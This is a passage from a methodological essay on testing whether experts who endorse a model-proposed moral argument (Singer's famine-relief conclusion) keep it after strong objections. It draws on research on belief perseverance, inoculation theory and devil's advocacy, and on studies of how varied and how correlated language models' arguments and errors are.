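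Signed answers have some advantages. Experts may take more care over an opinion that colleagues will see, and the public may give more weight to named ethicists than to anonymous ones. A signature would also discourage experts from drifting towards their colleagues' views, though this matters less when they answer separately.

On balance, private answers seem better. Each expert can use a code number, and someone outside the team can keep the list that links codes to names. After the last round, the organisers can publish the names of experts who agree to it. The organisers should explain all this before anyone answers, because many of the students in the anonymous version didn't realise their answers were anonymous.

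Privacy won't remove the commitment completely. Even the students who wiped their pads made a third fewer errors than those who wrote nothing. This may be partly because writing an answer down stopped them from misremembering what they first thought, and the organisers want to keep that benefit.

The organisers can also avoid reminding endorsers of their first answer. Siebert and Siebert used different questions each time they measured opinions, so that participants couldn't just repeat themselves. Organisers of an objection test can't vary the main question, because a small change in wording may turn Singer's strong principle into the moderate one. But they can add questions about particular cases and change the cases between rounds. For example, they might ask in one round whether it is wrong to buy an expensive coat for its looks, and in the next ask about a holiday.

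### A confidence scale or a yes-or-no answer

Yes-or-no answers are easy to give and to count, but an expert who accepts the conclusion can then express doubt only by reversing her answer, so she may keep the doubt to herself. A confidence scale lets her report less confidence without declaring that she was wrong, though it is unclear whether this makes her less committed to her first answer.

In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), 1,096 psychologists read summaries of published studies and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the results of large attempts to repeat the studies and gave new estimates without seeing their old ones. Their estimates moved in the direction of the new evidence, but by less than a Bayesian model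 calculated for a perfectly rational person with the same starting beliefs. Asking for a yes or no instead of a probability would have missed much of this shortfall.

Asking for probabilities also causes some problems. McDiarmid excluded 139 further participants who said they hadn't understood critical questions, although the study recruited people with graduate training in psychology. The model also couldn't handle complete certainty, so McDiarmid changed answers of 0 and 100 per cent to 0.25 and 99.75. An organiser could avoid this recoding by offering a scale from 1 to 99.

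I would ask the yes-or-no question first, then the scale question. The organisers need the yes-or-no answer to decide who counts as an endorser, and the scale shows how close an expert is to changing her mind.

### Asking what would change her mind

Organisers might also ask each expert at the start what would make her give up the conclusion. She may then find it harder to dismiss an objection that she has already said would matter. In support of this, Ebersole (2019) found in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* that when people committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before knowing the results, their evaluations no longer depended on their initial beliefs, and they changed their beliefs more.

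Making a prediction can help in a similar way. In *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (samples of 704 and 1,073 people), some participants predicted the evidence on an ideological question before seeing it. Those whose predictions were far off changed their beliefs more than people who only read the evidence. McDiarmid also asked some of the psychologists how they would respond to six possible results, and they later changed their minds about as much as they had predicted.

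Asking experts in advance what would change their minds is harder in ethics than in science, because describing a philosophical objection in any detail reveals the objection itself, whereas a scientist can describe a study without knowing its result. If the organisers leave the question open-ended, the expert will probably list objections she already knows and has rejected. Thinking about these may also prepare her to resist stronger versions, an effect known as inoculation. And an expert who writes "nothing would change my mind" has made a new commitment that is worse than the original.

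A question that mentions no particular objection avoids most of this. The organisers could ask, "If you met an objection to the argument's weakest premise and could find no reply, how confident would you be in the conclusion?" Suppose an expert says 40 per cent. If she later admits that she has no reply to such an objection but remains at 80 per cent, the organisers can ask her why. She may have a good answer, such as having since thought of a better argument for the same conclusion.

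### Imagining that the conclusion is false

Another approach is to have endorsers imagine that they are wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on assessing new evidence about social issues and one on checking impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. So an instruction to "keep an open mind" at the top of the questionnaire would probably reduce bias less than a specific task like this one.

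Siebert and Siebert compared several such tasks in the 251 people who still held the false belief about firefighters after the retraction. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, and its average fell from 5.33 to 4.78. Another group read three arguments for the opposite view, then spent time thinking about them and looking for more. Its average fell from 5.40 to 3.87, about its level before the false study. The average hardly changed in a group that did an unrelated task.

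People who ignored a bare retraction still responded to reasons, which is encouraging for objection tests because endorsers will also read ready-made arguments against what they believe. But the researchers had planted the belief that everyone in that experiment held, so moving back towards where they started was an improvement. In an objection test, imagining the opposite may also lead some endorsers to abandon a sound conclusion.

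I would have experts imagine the opposite after they hear the critics' objections and just before their second answer, as in the more successful of the two groups. If they did it before their first answer, fewer would endorse the conclusion on impulse, but they would also have rehearsed replies to their own, possibly weak, objections. I would also keep the exercise short, because in one experiment people who listed many reasons for an alternative outcome held on to the original belief more than people who listed a few.

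### Can objections make a belief stronger?

Some researchers have worried about a *backfire effect*, in which counterevidence strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. If this happened often, an objection test would itself make endorsers more confident.

Later work suggests that the backfire effect is rare. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research in 2020 and found that studies had widely failed to reproduce the effect, even under conditions that should have favoured it. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers who first proposed it, wrote in 2021 that other factors probably explain why misinformation persists. Belief perseverance is a different problem, in which people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. So organisers needn't hold back strong objections for fear of hardening endorsers' views, although an individual may become more certain after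 resisting an attack.

### A baseline questionnaire

Most of this evidence comes from students or members of the public, and nearly all of it concerns matters of fact, though experts are susceptible too. In one experiment, 19 scientists with doctorates learned a false formula that made spheres seem 50 per cent larger than they are, then measured the volume of real spheres with water. All but one kept using the formula. No measurement can check a moral conclusion this way, so nobody can say how much an endorser ought to change their view. Writing a defence may also commit philosophers less than it committed the Stanford students, because philosophers often argue for positions they don't hold, or it may commit them more, because they are better at finding reasons.

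With those doubts in mind, a reasonable questionnaire for the first round would ask every expert to do the following, in this order.

1. Summarise the argument in two or three sentences, without saying whether you agree with it.
2. Say whether the conclusion is correct: yes, no or undecided.
3. Give the probability that it is correct, from 1 to 99 per cent.
4. Rate your confidence in each of the listed premises on the same scale.
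5. Say how confident you would be in the conclusion if you met an objection to its weakest premise and could find no reply.
6. Judge two or three particular cases to which the conclusion applies.

Experts give their main answer before rating the premises, because rating them one by one might change their overall view. A note at the top should explain who can see the answers, and say that the organisers will ask for each expert's opinion again in a later round and have no preference about whether it changes.

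## Keeping the original argument from disarming the objections in advance

The text experts read before the baseline questionnaire can also affect how they respond to objections later. Suppose the proposing model's argument for Singer's conclusion includes a rebuttal of the view that distance matters morally. An expert who reads the distance objection a week later already has a reply to it. If she keeps the conclusion, the reply may have been a good one, or she may have found the objection easy to dismiss because she had met it before.

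Psychologists call a text that raises and answers objections to its own conclusion a *two-sided message*. Its readers tend to be harder to persuade of the opposite conclusion than readers of a one-sided message, which gives only the points in favour. The main explanation comes from research on inoculation.

### McGuire's experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared some beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no defences. He thought people avoid arguments against their beliefs, so they feel sure of beliefs they have never had to defend. *Inoculation* makes a belief harder to shift by first exposing the person who holds it to weakened or already answered arguments against it, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

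McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this with 168 students and four health beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible." The students underlined the main point of each paragraph in what they thought was a test of analytic ability. A *supportive* message gave two reasons for a belief. A *refutational* message raised two objections to it and answered them in detail. An attack then developed two objections at length, either the ones the student had just seen answered or two new ones. As an example of a new objection, a student might read a reply to the worry that yearly check-ups would overwhelm doctors, then an attack claiming that the check-ups encourage hypochondria.

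The table gives the average strength of belief on a 15-point scale.

| What the students read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive message, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational message, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutational message, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Both kinds of message, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

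Reading answers to the objections beforehand protected students' beliefs almost completely against those objections but not at all against new ones. Supporting reasons did little by themselves, but they helped against new objections when students had also read a refutation. McGuire thought the refutation alerted students that they might be wrong, which made them pay attention to the reasons.

The supportive message also raised belief more than any other when no attack followed, to 13.48, but it protected least against the objections that a refutation had answered. So organisers can't tell from an expert's first-round confidence whether the text has prepared her for objections.

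Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated an experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis with 679 Dutch students. The beliefs tested were that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education is important. Two to seven days after the first message, everyone read a strong attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutational message, 2.40 among those who had read a supportive one, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. For antibiotics alone, the refutational message had no clear advantage over reading nothing.

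The students who read the refutations also started slightly lower, so the final averages were closer together, at 11.51, 10.97 and 10.91. Mentioning objections may have slightly reduced initial support for the belief. The same could happen when a proposing model mentions objections to its own argument.

### Threat, prepared answers and delay

Inoculation is supposed to work in two ways. *Threat* is a person's recognition that her position is vulnerable, which motivates her to defend it. *Refutational pre-emption* supplies material for the defence by raising particular objections and answering them. In an example from *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016), a message warns teenagers that their friends will press them to smoke, then answers the claim that smoking isn't really harmful. The message is *refutational-same* if the friends later use that claim,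 and *refutational-different* if they use another one.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, covering 54 cases, found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had read a supportive message or nothing. Judging by the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote from it, the average advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations over reading nothing and 0.2 over reading a supportive message. These effects are fairly small but large enough to distort a survival rate.

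The meta-analysis found refutational-same and refutational-different treatments about equally effective, which conflicts with McGuire's table. McGuire suggested that people in his experiment may have needed more time to think of further reasons. They faced the attack immediately, whereas in two earlier studies the attack came two days or a week later, and a refutation did protect people against new objections. If he was right, protection should first grow and then fade, but Banas and Rains found about the same resistance after no delay as after a moderate one, with a decline after two weeks. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (Alshakhsi, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2025) still describes the findings on same and different objections as mixed. Organisers therefore can't assume that readers will be unprepared for an objection because the first text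 left it out.

Waiting longer may help a little. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, in which the effects of written and video inoculation could last a month and memory-focused reminders could strengthen them again. This is a problem for an objection test, because endorsers need to reread the argument before they can judge an objection to it fairly, and rereading a two-sided text would also remind them of its replies.

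Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, suggest that a person may need a threshold level of threat to start defending her position, with no added resistance beyond it. If so, making a warning milder might not help much, because even a mild one could be enough to start that defense.

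### Would moral experts respond in the same way?

McGuire doubted that all of his results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a motive to collect reasons for it, so he expected supportive messages to protect such beliefs better than they protected the belief that brushing one's teeth is worthwhile. Moral philosophers know that critics will attack almost anything they say, so a passing mention of an objection will hardly surprise them.

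On the other hand, an ethicist who accepted a conclusion last week has had no practice defending it, just as McGuire's subjects had had no practice defending truisms. Later researchers also used inoculation successfully on contested issues, and on people who didn't yet hold the desired view, which they call *therapeutic* inoculation. A therapeutic message has to change people's minds and then protect the new opinion, which is roughly what a proposing model's two-sided argument would do to an expert who began by disagreeing.

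Much of this evidence comes from students and schoolchildren, and the results vary. In *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on 123 Hong Kong students. The inoculation message did better than a supportive one, but there was little evidence that it did better than no message. It seems reasonable to expect some effect on experts, probably smaller than the average for students, and to design the test to detect it.

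### Weak objections first, and warnings

The organisers can inoculate endorsers by accident even if the proposing model's argument is one-sided. Suppose they send endorsers five objections to Singer's argument, ordered from weakest to strongest. The first is that the refugees might not want help, and the second is that £5 is too little to matter. An ethicist can answer both quickly. By the time she reaches the demandingness objection, she has practised defending the conclusion and may have formed a low opinion of its critics.

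This is an inference from inoculation theory. In the usual experiment, the researchers supply an answer along with the weak objection, whereas here the endorser has to find one. But researchers have also tested *active* refutation, in which participants write their own answers. Compton and colleagues report that the 2010 meta-analysis found this about as effective as reading answers. Organisers lose nothing by putting the strongest objection first. They could also drop objections that no competent critic would press, since these do little except give the endorser practice.

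A warning may have a similar effect. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that researchers who study attitude change usually don't tell participants to expect a persuasive message, partly because they think a warning would create resistance. The inoculation message in the Hong Kong study warned readers of arguments "so persuasive that they may cause you to question your attitude". An invitation that promised ethicists "the most powerful objections ever assembled" would give them much the same warning.

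Organisers can't hide the design completely, because experts should know what they are agreeing to, but they can tell everyone in neutral terms that there will be a later round with further reading. Question 5 of the baseline questionnaire, about meeting an objection the expert can't answer, is harder to make neutral because it is a mild warning. Organisers can test whether it makes a difference by including it for a random half of the experts.

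### Isn't a good answer just knowledge?

An obvious reply is that a good argument should deal with objections. Mill expected people to be able to answer the other side, so it would be odd to penalise a model for supplying the answers. If an ethicist resists the distance objection because Singer has shown her what is wrong with it, she has learned something about whether distance matters morally. We don't say that a student has been "inoculated" against the trick proof that 2 equals 1 when she rejects it because she knows it divides by zero.

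Removing every reply from an argument to make readers easier to persuade would produce more reversals, but many of those reversals would be mistakes. However, a reply can protect a belief without being sound. After his experiment, McGuire told the students that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily respecting the evidence or expert opinion. The refutations had protected the students' beliefs even though the students had no way of checking the supposed facts in them. One of the four beliefs, that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, is no longer standard medical advice.

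Signal detection theory, which is used in misinformation research, gives a more exact way to describe the difference. It separates how well people *discriminate* between true and false items from their *criterion*, which is how readily they call anything false. Someone who rejects every news story will reject all the fake ones without having learned to tell them from the real ones. Similarly, an endorser with a sound answer should be able to dismiss the objections it answers and still take others seriously, while one who has merely become resistant will dismiss good and bad objections alike.

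Recent reviews disagree about whether inoculation improves people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information or makes them more sceptical overall. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing overall scepticism. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments and 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training didn't improve discrimination and made people more likely to judge information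 false. Paying people did improve discrimination, without changing their overall tendency to judge information false.

The two reviews may not really contradict each other, since they used different methods and the second covered a wider range of treatments. A third, widely cited meta-analysis does not settle the matter, because *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raised serious concerns about its methods. Organisers of an objection test therefore have to measure the difference themselves.

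### Comparing a one-sided and a two-sided version

The most direct way is to write two versions of the argument and randomly assign experts to them. In the Singer example, both versions would contain the strong principle, the drowning child and the conclusion. The two-sided version would add Singer's replies to two objections, that the refugees are far away and that millions of other people could help. The one-sided version would instead add detail about the refugees to match the length. Neither would include his reply to the demandingness objection.

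Even the one-sided version would contain some replies to objections. The strong principle's condition about comparable moral importance already answers the complaint that Singer would have us ruin our lives for trivial benefits. The organisers can't remove that condition without changing the argument.

In the second round, endorsers from both groups first read the demandingness objection, which is probably the strongest and wasn't covered in either text, and say whether they still accept the conclusion. They then read the distance objection and answer again. The objection that a child in front of us is more salient would be a poor choice for the new objection, because Singer's reply about distance appeals to impartiality. Impartiality also counts against salience, so readers of the two-sided version could legitimately reuse that reply.

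If the two-sided group still accepts the conclusion more often after the distance objection, but not after the others, the reply about distance is the likely cause, and the next question is whether that reply is any good. If the group also does so after the demandingness objection, which its text didn't cover, general resistance becomes a more plausible explanation. Another possible explanation is that readers who have seen good replies to two objections expect there to be a good reply to a third. They have some reason to expect this, though not much, since the author chose which two to mention.

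To test whether the distance reply protects the conclusion because it is sound, the organisers could give some experts a weaker reply. A third version of the text could leave out Singer's appeal to impartiality and argue that distance makes no moral difference simply because relief organisations can now reach distant people. That argument is weak because someone might think we owe less to distant people even when we can easily help them. If this version protected the conclusion as well as the full reply did, the quality of the reasoning would explain little of the protection. The organisers would have to tell these experts afterwards that the reply had been deliberately weakened.

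The critics should also take account of replies that endorsers have already read. Singer has already answered the objection that the refugee is thousands of miles away, so repeating it would be pointless. A better objection would grant that everyone's life matters equally, but argue that this doesn't settle what each of us must do for different people. Most people think parents may do more for their own children than for other children whose lives matter just as much, so valuing everyone's life equally seems compatible with having unequal duties.

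### Counting everyone who read each version

Survival rates can be misleading here because the two texts may lead different experts to endorse the conclusion. Suppose 100 experts read each version, with these invented results.

| | One-sided version | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 100 | 100 |
| Endorsed the conclusion | 30 | 24 |
| Still endorsed it after the objections | 18 | 18 |
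| Survival rate | 60% | 75% |

The same number of experts accept the conclusion at the end whichever version they read, so the two-sided argument's higher survival rate may not show that it made its endorsers more resistant to objections. Six people who would have dropped the conclusion in the second round may instead have declined to endorse it in the first, because they had already read about the objections. The organisers should therefore compare final acceptance among everyone who read each version, as well as the survival rates.

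The larger problem is finding enough experts. If a two-sided text affected ethicists as much as inoculation affected the average participant in the 2010 meta-analysis, a survival rate of 60 per cent would rise to about 75 per cent. The organisers would need around 150 endorsers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Comparing confidence ratings would reduce this to about 90, still far more than the 12 endorsers a panel of 40 might produce.

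McGuire got more information from each student by using four beliefs and a different combination of messages for each belief. Organisers with several conclusions to test could do the same by giving each expert some one-sided and some two-sided arguments. The drawback is that one treatment can affect another, since an ethicist who has just read two careful two-sided essays may wonder what the one-sided essay leaves out. The organisers could also run the comparison on graduate students in philosophy, who are easier to find in large numbers, and use the results to decide how to write the text for the experts.

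A panel too small for any comparison should probably read the one-sided version, with a note that it gives only the case in favour. The organisers can withhold the proposing model's replies until the endorsers have responded to the objections, then show them the replies and ask again whether they accept the conclusion. Some who gave up the conclusion will probably return to it. This wouldn't by itself show that the replies were sound, because in McGuire's experiment refutations restored belief after an attack about as well as they protected it beforehand. But the organisers would at least know which experts had kept the conclusion without seeing the replies.

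## Finding the strongest objections, from people and from a second model

Once the endorsers have given their first answers, the organisers need to show them the strongest objections available. "Strongest" can mean the objection that would most undermine the conclusion if true, the one experts find most convincing, or the one that is hardest to answer.

Objections to Singer's argument can be strong in one sense and weak in another. If famine relief caused more deaths in the long run than it prevented, his conclusion would fail, but few experts would believe this without a great deal of evidence. The demandingness objection probably convinces more philosophers, but it does less damage, since someone who accepts it can still think that affluent people ought to give quite a lot. A sceptic who keeps asking how anyone knows that suffering is bad may be the hardest critic to answer, but that question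 applies equally to every moral conclusion, so it gives an ethicist no special reason to give up this one.

An objection test should expose any flaw, so the organisers need objections that are both plausible and damaging. They could ask raters how likely each objection is to be correct, and how many percentage points of confidence an endorser ought to lose if it is. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough ranking. Suppose raters give the claim that relief causes deaths a 3 per cent chance of being correct, with a loss of 70 points if it is. They give the demandingness objection a 30 per cent chance and a loss of 40 points. The scores are about 2 and 12, so the demandingness objection ranks higher. The organisers should separately record how hard each objection is to answer, which will help them interpret cases where an endorser keeps the conclusion without offering a reply.

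Persuasiveness can also be a poor guide to an argument's quality, at least when models do the judging. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four language models favoured on 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate. Models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured. But when another model compared a debater's arguments for each side, it rated the ones against the debater's own view more highly, particularly for clarity and relevance. Organisers who choose the objection that wins the most debates might therefore discard a better one.

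### Where to look

Published critics are the obvious place to start when the conclusion is old. Singer's critics have had more than fifty years to improve their objections, and they sincerely hold them. A novel conclusion has no critics yet, but the organisers can borrow objections from debates about similar claims. The objection that a duty is too demanding, for example, applies to almost any new duty that would require large sacrifices.

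An open prize can reach people the organisers would not have thought to ask. The writer Sam Harris's Moral Landscape Challenge, for example, invited essays against the thesis of one of his books. Looking outside the field makes sense, since Church, who raised the objection to Ayer's verification principle, was mainly a mathematical logician. But somebody has to read all the entries, and people who enter for the money may not believe what they write.

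The organisers can also pay experts who rejected the conclusion in the first round to write up their objections. If 28 of 40 experts rejected it, most of the 28 presumably had a reason. Some will have misread a premise, but the organisers can easily check for that.

People who really disagree also have a motive to find flaws. Scientists use this motive in *adversarial collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman's term for projects in which researchers with opposing views design a test together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe the hope that such projects can break deadlocked debates. Mayo, in *Severity and adversarial collaborations*, connects them with her idea of a severe test, because each side will try hard to find flaws in the other's predictions.

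A second model is the easiest source of objections. It can produce hundreds in an afternoon, and it has no working relationships that criticism could damage. But it objects because someone instructed it to, so it may object even to a sound conclusion.

### Does it matter whether the critic believes the objection?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that playing devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. In an early experiment that she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Each participant favoured a low award. In some groups, another member appeared to argue for a high one, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted her messages, which were identical in both cases. People who faced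 the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups either didn't know the advocate's own view, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she believed it. They discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with the same script in every condition, and then proposed solutions. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. Even the advocate known to believe her own arguments made no significant difference.

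*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop people looking only for information that supported the option they preferred. Devil's advocates may still be useful alongside real opponents. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to put money into a losing option when they had both a devil's advocate and members who really disagreed. An essay in The Point adds that a devil's advocate is well placed to look for information that nobody has shared yet, because she isn't trying to reach agreement.

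Nemeth's dissenters all used the same words, so her results concern how people react to an objection and don't show that sincere critics come up with better ones. *All mouth and trousers* (2023), a study of lying, provides a little evidence that they do. In it, 55 people defended their real opinion about protest actions and 55 pretended to hold a different one. The sincere group gave more reasons, and their reasons sounded clearer and more plausible. These were spoken interviews, though, and philosophers have far more practice arguing for positions they don't hold. Sincerity seems worth looking for in a human critic, but a lack of it is no reason to reject a good objection from a model.

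In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also suggests that a long written case for the opposite view comes close to sincere dissent if its writer has to defend it under questioning. The organisers could have an objecting model write such a case, then question the model about it before they use its objections.

### Argument collapse

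A bigger doubt about using models to raise objections is whether they would find an unusual one. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions from five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax). They used a model to identify each essay's main argument and to label every pair of arguments in a debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Two human annotators each agreed with that model 93 per cent of the time about whether a pair substantially overlapped, meaning it was either equivalent or strongly overlapping.

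An argument counted as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other from the same group, human or model. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument.

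Asking the models for variety helped. The researchers told each model to write essays whose claims differed as widely as possible, then counted how many of the distinct human arguments appeared in them.

| Newspaper debates, models asked for variety | Human arguments recovered |
|---|---|
| One model | 50–55% |
| Five models pooled | 73.9% |
| Five models pooled, arguments made by several writers | 98.1% |
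| Five models pooled, arguments made by one writer | 67.8% |

The last row matters most for an objection test, because a novel objection is one that hardly anybody would think of, which makes it more like the arguments that only one writer made. Five models together missed about a third of those. They might miss a larger share of objections that are new to the whole field, since an argument made by only one of the five or so writers in a newspaper debate can still be familiar elsewhere. In longer essays from *Boston Review* forums, which are closer to academic writing, the pooled models recovered only 63.1 per cent of human arguments.

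The models did better at producing new arguments. When they were asked for variety, between about 40 and 52 per cent of their arguments for the newspaper debates, depending on the model, matched none that a human writer had made. Some of these may have been good arguments that people had missed. But some arguments are rare because they are bad, and Kim and colleagues measured the arguments' variety, not their quality.

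Models also tended to support the same main argument in similar ways. When they weren't asked for variety, only 9.1 per cent of their supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0 per cent of people's, and people more often cited a particular case or a concrete remedy. A model's version of the demandingness objection might be about the importance of personal projects, while a human critic would describe a nurse who could never take a holiday. The general version is easier to dismiss, so a person may need to improve it before it is the strongest form of the objection.

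### Why a second model may miss what the first one missed

The same figures suggest that the models tended to miss the same arguments. If each model recovered half of the human arguments and their omissions were independent, two models would together recover 75 per cent and five would recover 97 per cent. The five real models together recovered 73.9 per cent, slightly less than two independent models would have.

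Other studies have found similar overlaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since surprising events mislead everyone. The human figure also comes from separate research. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about a sample of 300 writing systems and tended to overattribute the same features to those systems. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.91.

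But some apparent blind spots aren't real. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. After correcting for this, Ali found only a marginal pattern, partly linked to two pairs of nearly identical models. This doesn't undermine the results on forecasts or written arguments, which have no answer letters, but it does suggest that organisers should count two versions of the same model as one critic.

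Choosing an objecting model unlike the proposing model should reduce the risk that both overlook the same consideration. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, compared with a chance rate estimated from other models. The organisers could use this measure to pick the candidates whose mistakes overlap least with the proposing model's. It is unknown whether models that differ on exam questions also differ in the moral considerations they overlook.

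### Considerations that the argument leaves out

Some objections depend on noticing that something the argument doesn't mention might matter. Singer's essay discusses the cost of helping, the distance to the refugees and the number of other people who could help. The repeatability objection starts from a different fact, which is that appeals for aid never stop.

Models have had trouble with this kind of noticing. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) first gave six models 12 published moral cases in which the relevant features were already prominent. Nearly 600 members of the public compared the answers in pairs, and every model did at least as well as lay people. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered morally.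 The lowest-ranked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win an estimated 41 per cent of comparisons with lay answers. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people.

The study was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers selected the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. Lay judges, however, may have underrated the philosophers by missing subtle points.

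Even so, the result suggests giving a model more than the argument when asking it for objections. For Singer's conclusion, the organisers could add reports from relief organisations and interviews with donors, and ask the model what the argument ignores in them. They could also recruit some critics from outside philosophy, such as relief workers, who might notice something about famines that ethicists would miss.

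### Instructing the objecting model

A model that is only told to check an argument may approve it. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied this problem in criminal cases, where the written facts tend to favour the prosecution. Their system had a language model decide first whether the act met the definition of a crime, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, and finally whether the accused was responsible. At each stage, the same model also acted as a defence lawyer, told to find grounds for reasonable doubt, and then reconsidered its decision.

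On one set of cases, the full system convicted 23.2 per cent of innocent defendants. It convicted 38.8 per cent without the lawyer, and 56.4 per cent when an ordinary critic replaced the lawyer. Jeong and Lee think the ordinary critic was worse than no critic because models tend to approve whatever account they receive unless they are specifically assigned to find reasons for doubt.

Police investigators also rated the defence arguments for 50 real cases without knowing which method had produced them. The dedicated lawyer's arguments averaged 4.42 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for those from a generic debate between models. One of the four criteria, resemblance to a professional legal opinion, may partly reflect style, but the gap was as wide on strength alone (4.52 against 2.88).

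The lawyer also led the system to wrongly acquit more guilty defendants, 21.6 per cent compared with 2.0 per cent without the lawyer. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a model they describe as already trained to detect innocence, that model acquitted nearly everyone. An objecting model with similar instructions may object to every conclusion, even sound ones, so people should screen its objections before the endorsers read them.

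Attacking in stages would also suit moral arguments. For Singer's argument, the organisers could ask for separate objections to the claim that such suffering is bad, to the strong principle, to the claim that donations prevent deaths, and to the step from these premises to the conclusion.

A model can also help opponents identify their disagreements. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models in a dispute between two camps of scientists. Both camps agreed that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, but they disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when those faces also belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. The models extracted each camp's claims, organised the disagreements and drafted experiments, which the scientists refined and ran. The overestimate did grow in the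 experiments, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The project had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much the models contributed. Ethicists have no experiment to settle their disputes, but a model could list which premise each critic rejects and why, and the critics could correct the list.

None of this is a reason to do without human critics. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that checked whether social science results could be reproduced. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams of people without AI.

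### A procedure for collecting and checking objections

The organisers could proceed as follows.

1. Ask human critics for their objections first, before they have seen a model's list that might steer them. Include experts who rejected the conclusion and a few people with practical knowledge of the subject.
2. Ask models from several families, other than the proposing model's, for objections to each premise. Request variety, and ask separately for considerations that the argument ignores.
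3. Label pairs of objections as Kim and colleagues did, and merge those that are equivalent or strongly overlap. Keep the best version and note how many critics raised it.
4. Edit the objections to a similar length and style, keeping any concrete examples.
5. Have people who reject the conclusion rank the objections without knowing who or what wrote them.
6. Check that these people recognise the highest-ranked objections as good statements of their side.
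7. Stop according to a rule fixed in advance.

*Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, distinguishes asking a model for the next most likely counterargument from asking it to raise views that people have overlooked. The separate request in step 2 follows this distinction.

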